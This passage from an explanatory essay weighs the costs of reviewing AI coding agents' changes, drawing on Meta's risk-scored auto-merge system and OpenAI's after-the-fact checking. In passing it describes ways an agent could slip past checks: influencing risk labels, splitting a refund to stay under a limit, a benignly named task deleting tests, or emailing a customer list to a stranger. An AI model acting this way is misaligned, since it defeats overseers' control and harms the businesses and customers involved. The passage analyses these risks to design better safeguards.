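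But a heavy burden doesn't always cause people to drop a check. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that, among public projects that received pull requests from agents, the share that merged all of them without review fell from 34 per cent in May 2025 to 13 per cent in February 2026. The firms in Chen and Stratton's study moved staff towards review instead of abandoning it, which led Woodruff to withdraw an earlier claim that most teams had begun to approve changes without reading them. Woodruff still worries that managers will cut corners later. In the economists' projection, software output rises 57.8 per cent by 2031 if review stays at its present pace and 341.4 per cent if it speeds up as fast as coding does. Time-to-approval figures would improve whether staff reviewed changes faster or approved them unread.

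The break-even rule can take account of this. If users switch the check off for a share s of actions, the share of harmful actions that gets through is

(1 − s)m₁ + s·m₀

Suppose a strict check misses only 5 per cent of harmful actions but is so tiresome that users disable it for 40 per cent of their work. If m₀ is still 85 per cent, then 37 per cent of harmful actions get through. A milder check that misses 20 per cent, but that users disable for only 5 per cent of their work, lets through 23 per cent. The inputs are invented too, and the results depend on users disabling the checks at random. The strict check does better than this if people disable it mainly for work they know to be safe, and may do worse if they disable it when they are in a hurry.

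### How much to separate

Some organisations want a separate check on everything. Newman and colleagues report that guidelines from OWASP and from Debian, a volunteer-run operating system, require a human to review every pull request. The best argument for a universal rule is that, with any exemption, somebody has to decide what is exempt. A label that marks an action as low-risk is itself a gating artifact, and an agent that can write or influence the label can avoid the check. If refunds below a limit are exempt, an agent could also split one large refund into twenty smaller ones that avoid the check, even without intending to.

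The cost of checking every action depends on who does the checking. In the invented example, an automated check is worth its cost once the typical loss exceeds $730, while a check that takes ten minutes of an engineer's time is worth it only once the typical loss exceeds $11,500. StrongDM, a software company, takes the opposite view from Debian on human review and tells its agents that code "must not be reviewed by humans". The checks may still be separate, because one agent can check another under a suitable arrangement.

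Meta reserves human review for riskier code changes. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that scores each change for the risk of a serious failure, has a language model review it, runs automated checks and merges it if everything passes. By default, changes written by people qualify only if they are among the safest 5 per cent. For Meta's own coding agent, each type of task needs a 60-day record without a serious failure and has a daily limit on automatic merges. By the time of the study, the system had merged more than 331,000 changes. These caused serious failures at one fiftieth of the rate of other changes, but the comparison favours the system because it accepts only changes that already looked safe.

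Risk scores can make limited review time much more effective. Adams and colleagues give the example of a score that flags 10 per cent of changes and catches 60 per cent of those that would cause a serious failure. A flagged change is then 13.5 times as likely to be harmful as an unflagged one. With the invented numbers, ten minutes of human review would be worth its cost on a flagged change if a failure would lose more than $1,900, but on an unflagged change only if it would lose more than $25,900.

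Meta also restricts some work by subject instead of by score. A person's change doesn't qualify for automatic approval if it touches code covered by Sarbanes-Oxley. To keep its agent from altering test systems unsupervised, Meta excludes tasks with words such as "test" in their names. The aim is sound, because those systems produce the artifacts that gate everyone else's work. But filtering by name is a weak safeguard, since a task called "clean up old files" might also delete tests.

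The remaining option is to let actions go ahead and check them afterwards. Lopopolo's team at OpenAI works largely this way, on the grounds that mistakes are easy to correct and waiting holds up work. Nothing waits for approval, so false denials no longer cost anything. The loss from a bad action is also smaller if somebody can reverse it quickly. A faulty refund change might cost the shop $20,000 if it ran for a month, but $200 if the shop restored the old version within an hour. At $200, the check in the invented example isn't worth its price.

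This works only if somebody notices the problem within the hour. The shop needs a record that the agent can't alter and somebody who acts on it. OpenAI's staff saw an alert about their package store in June but let the run continue. Some actions also can't be undone. The shop can restore last week's code and may recover a second refund from an honest customer, but it can't retrieve a customer list that the agent has emailed to a stranger.
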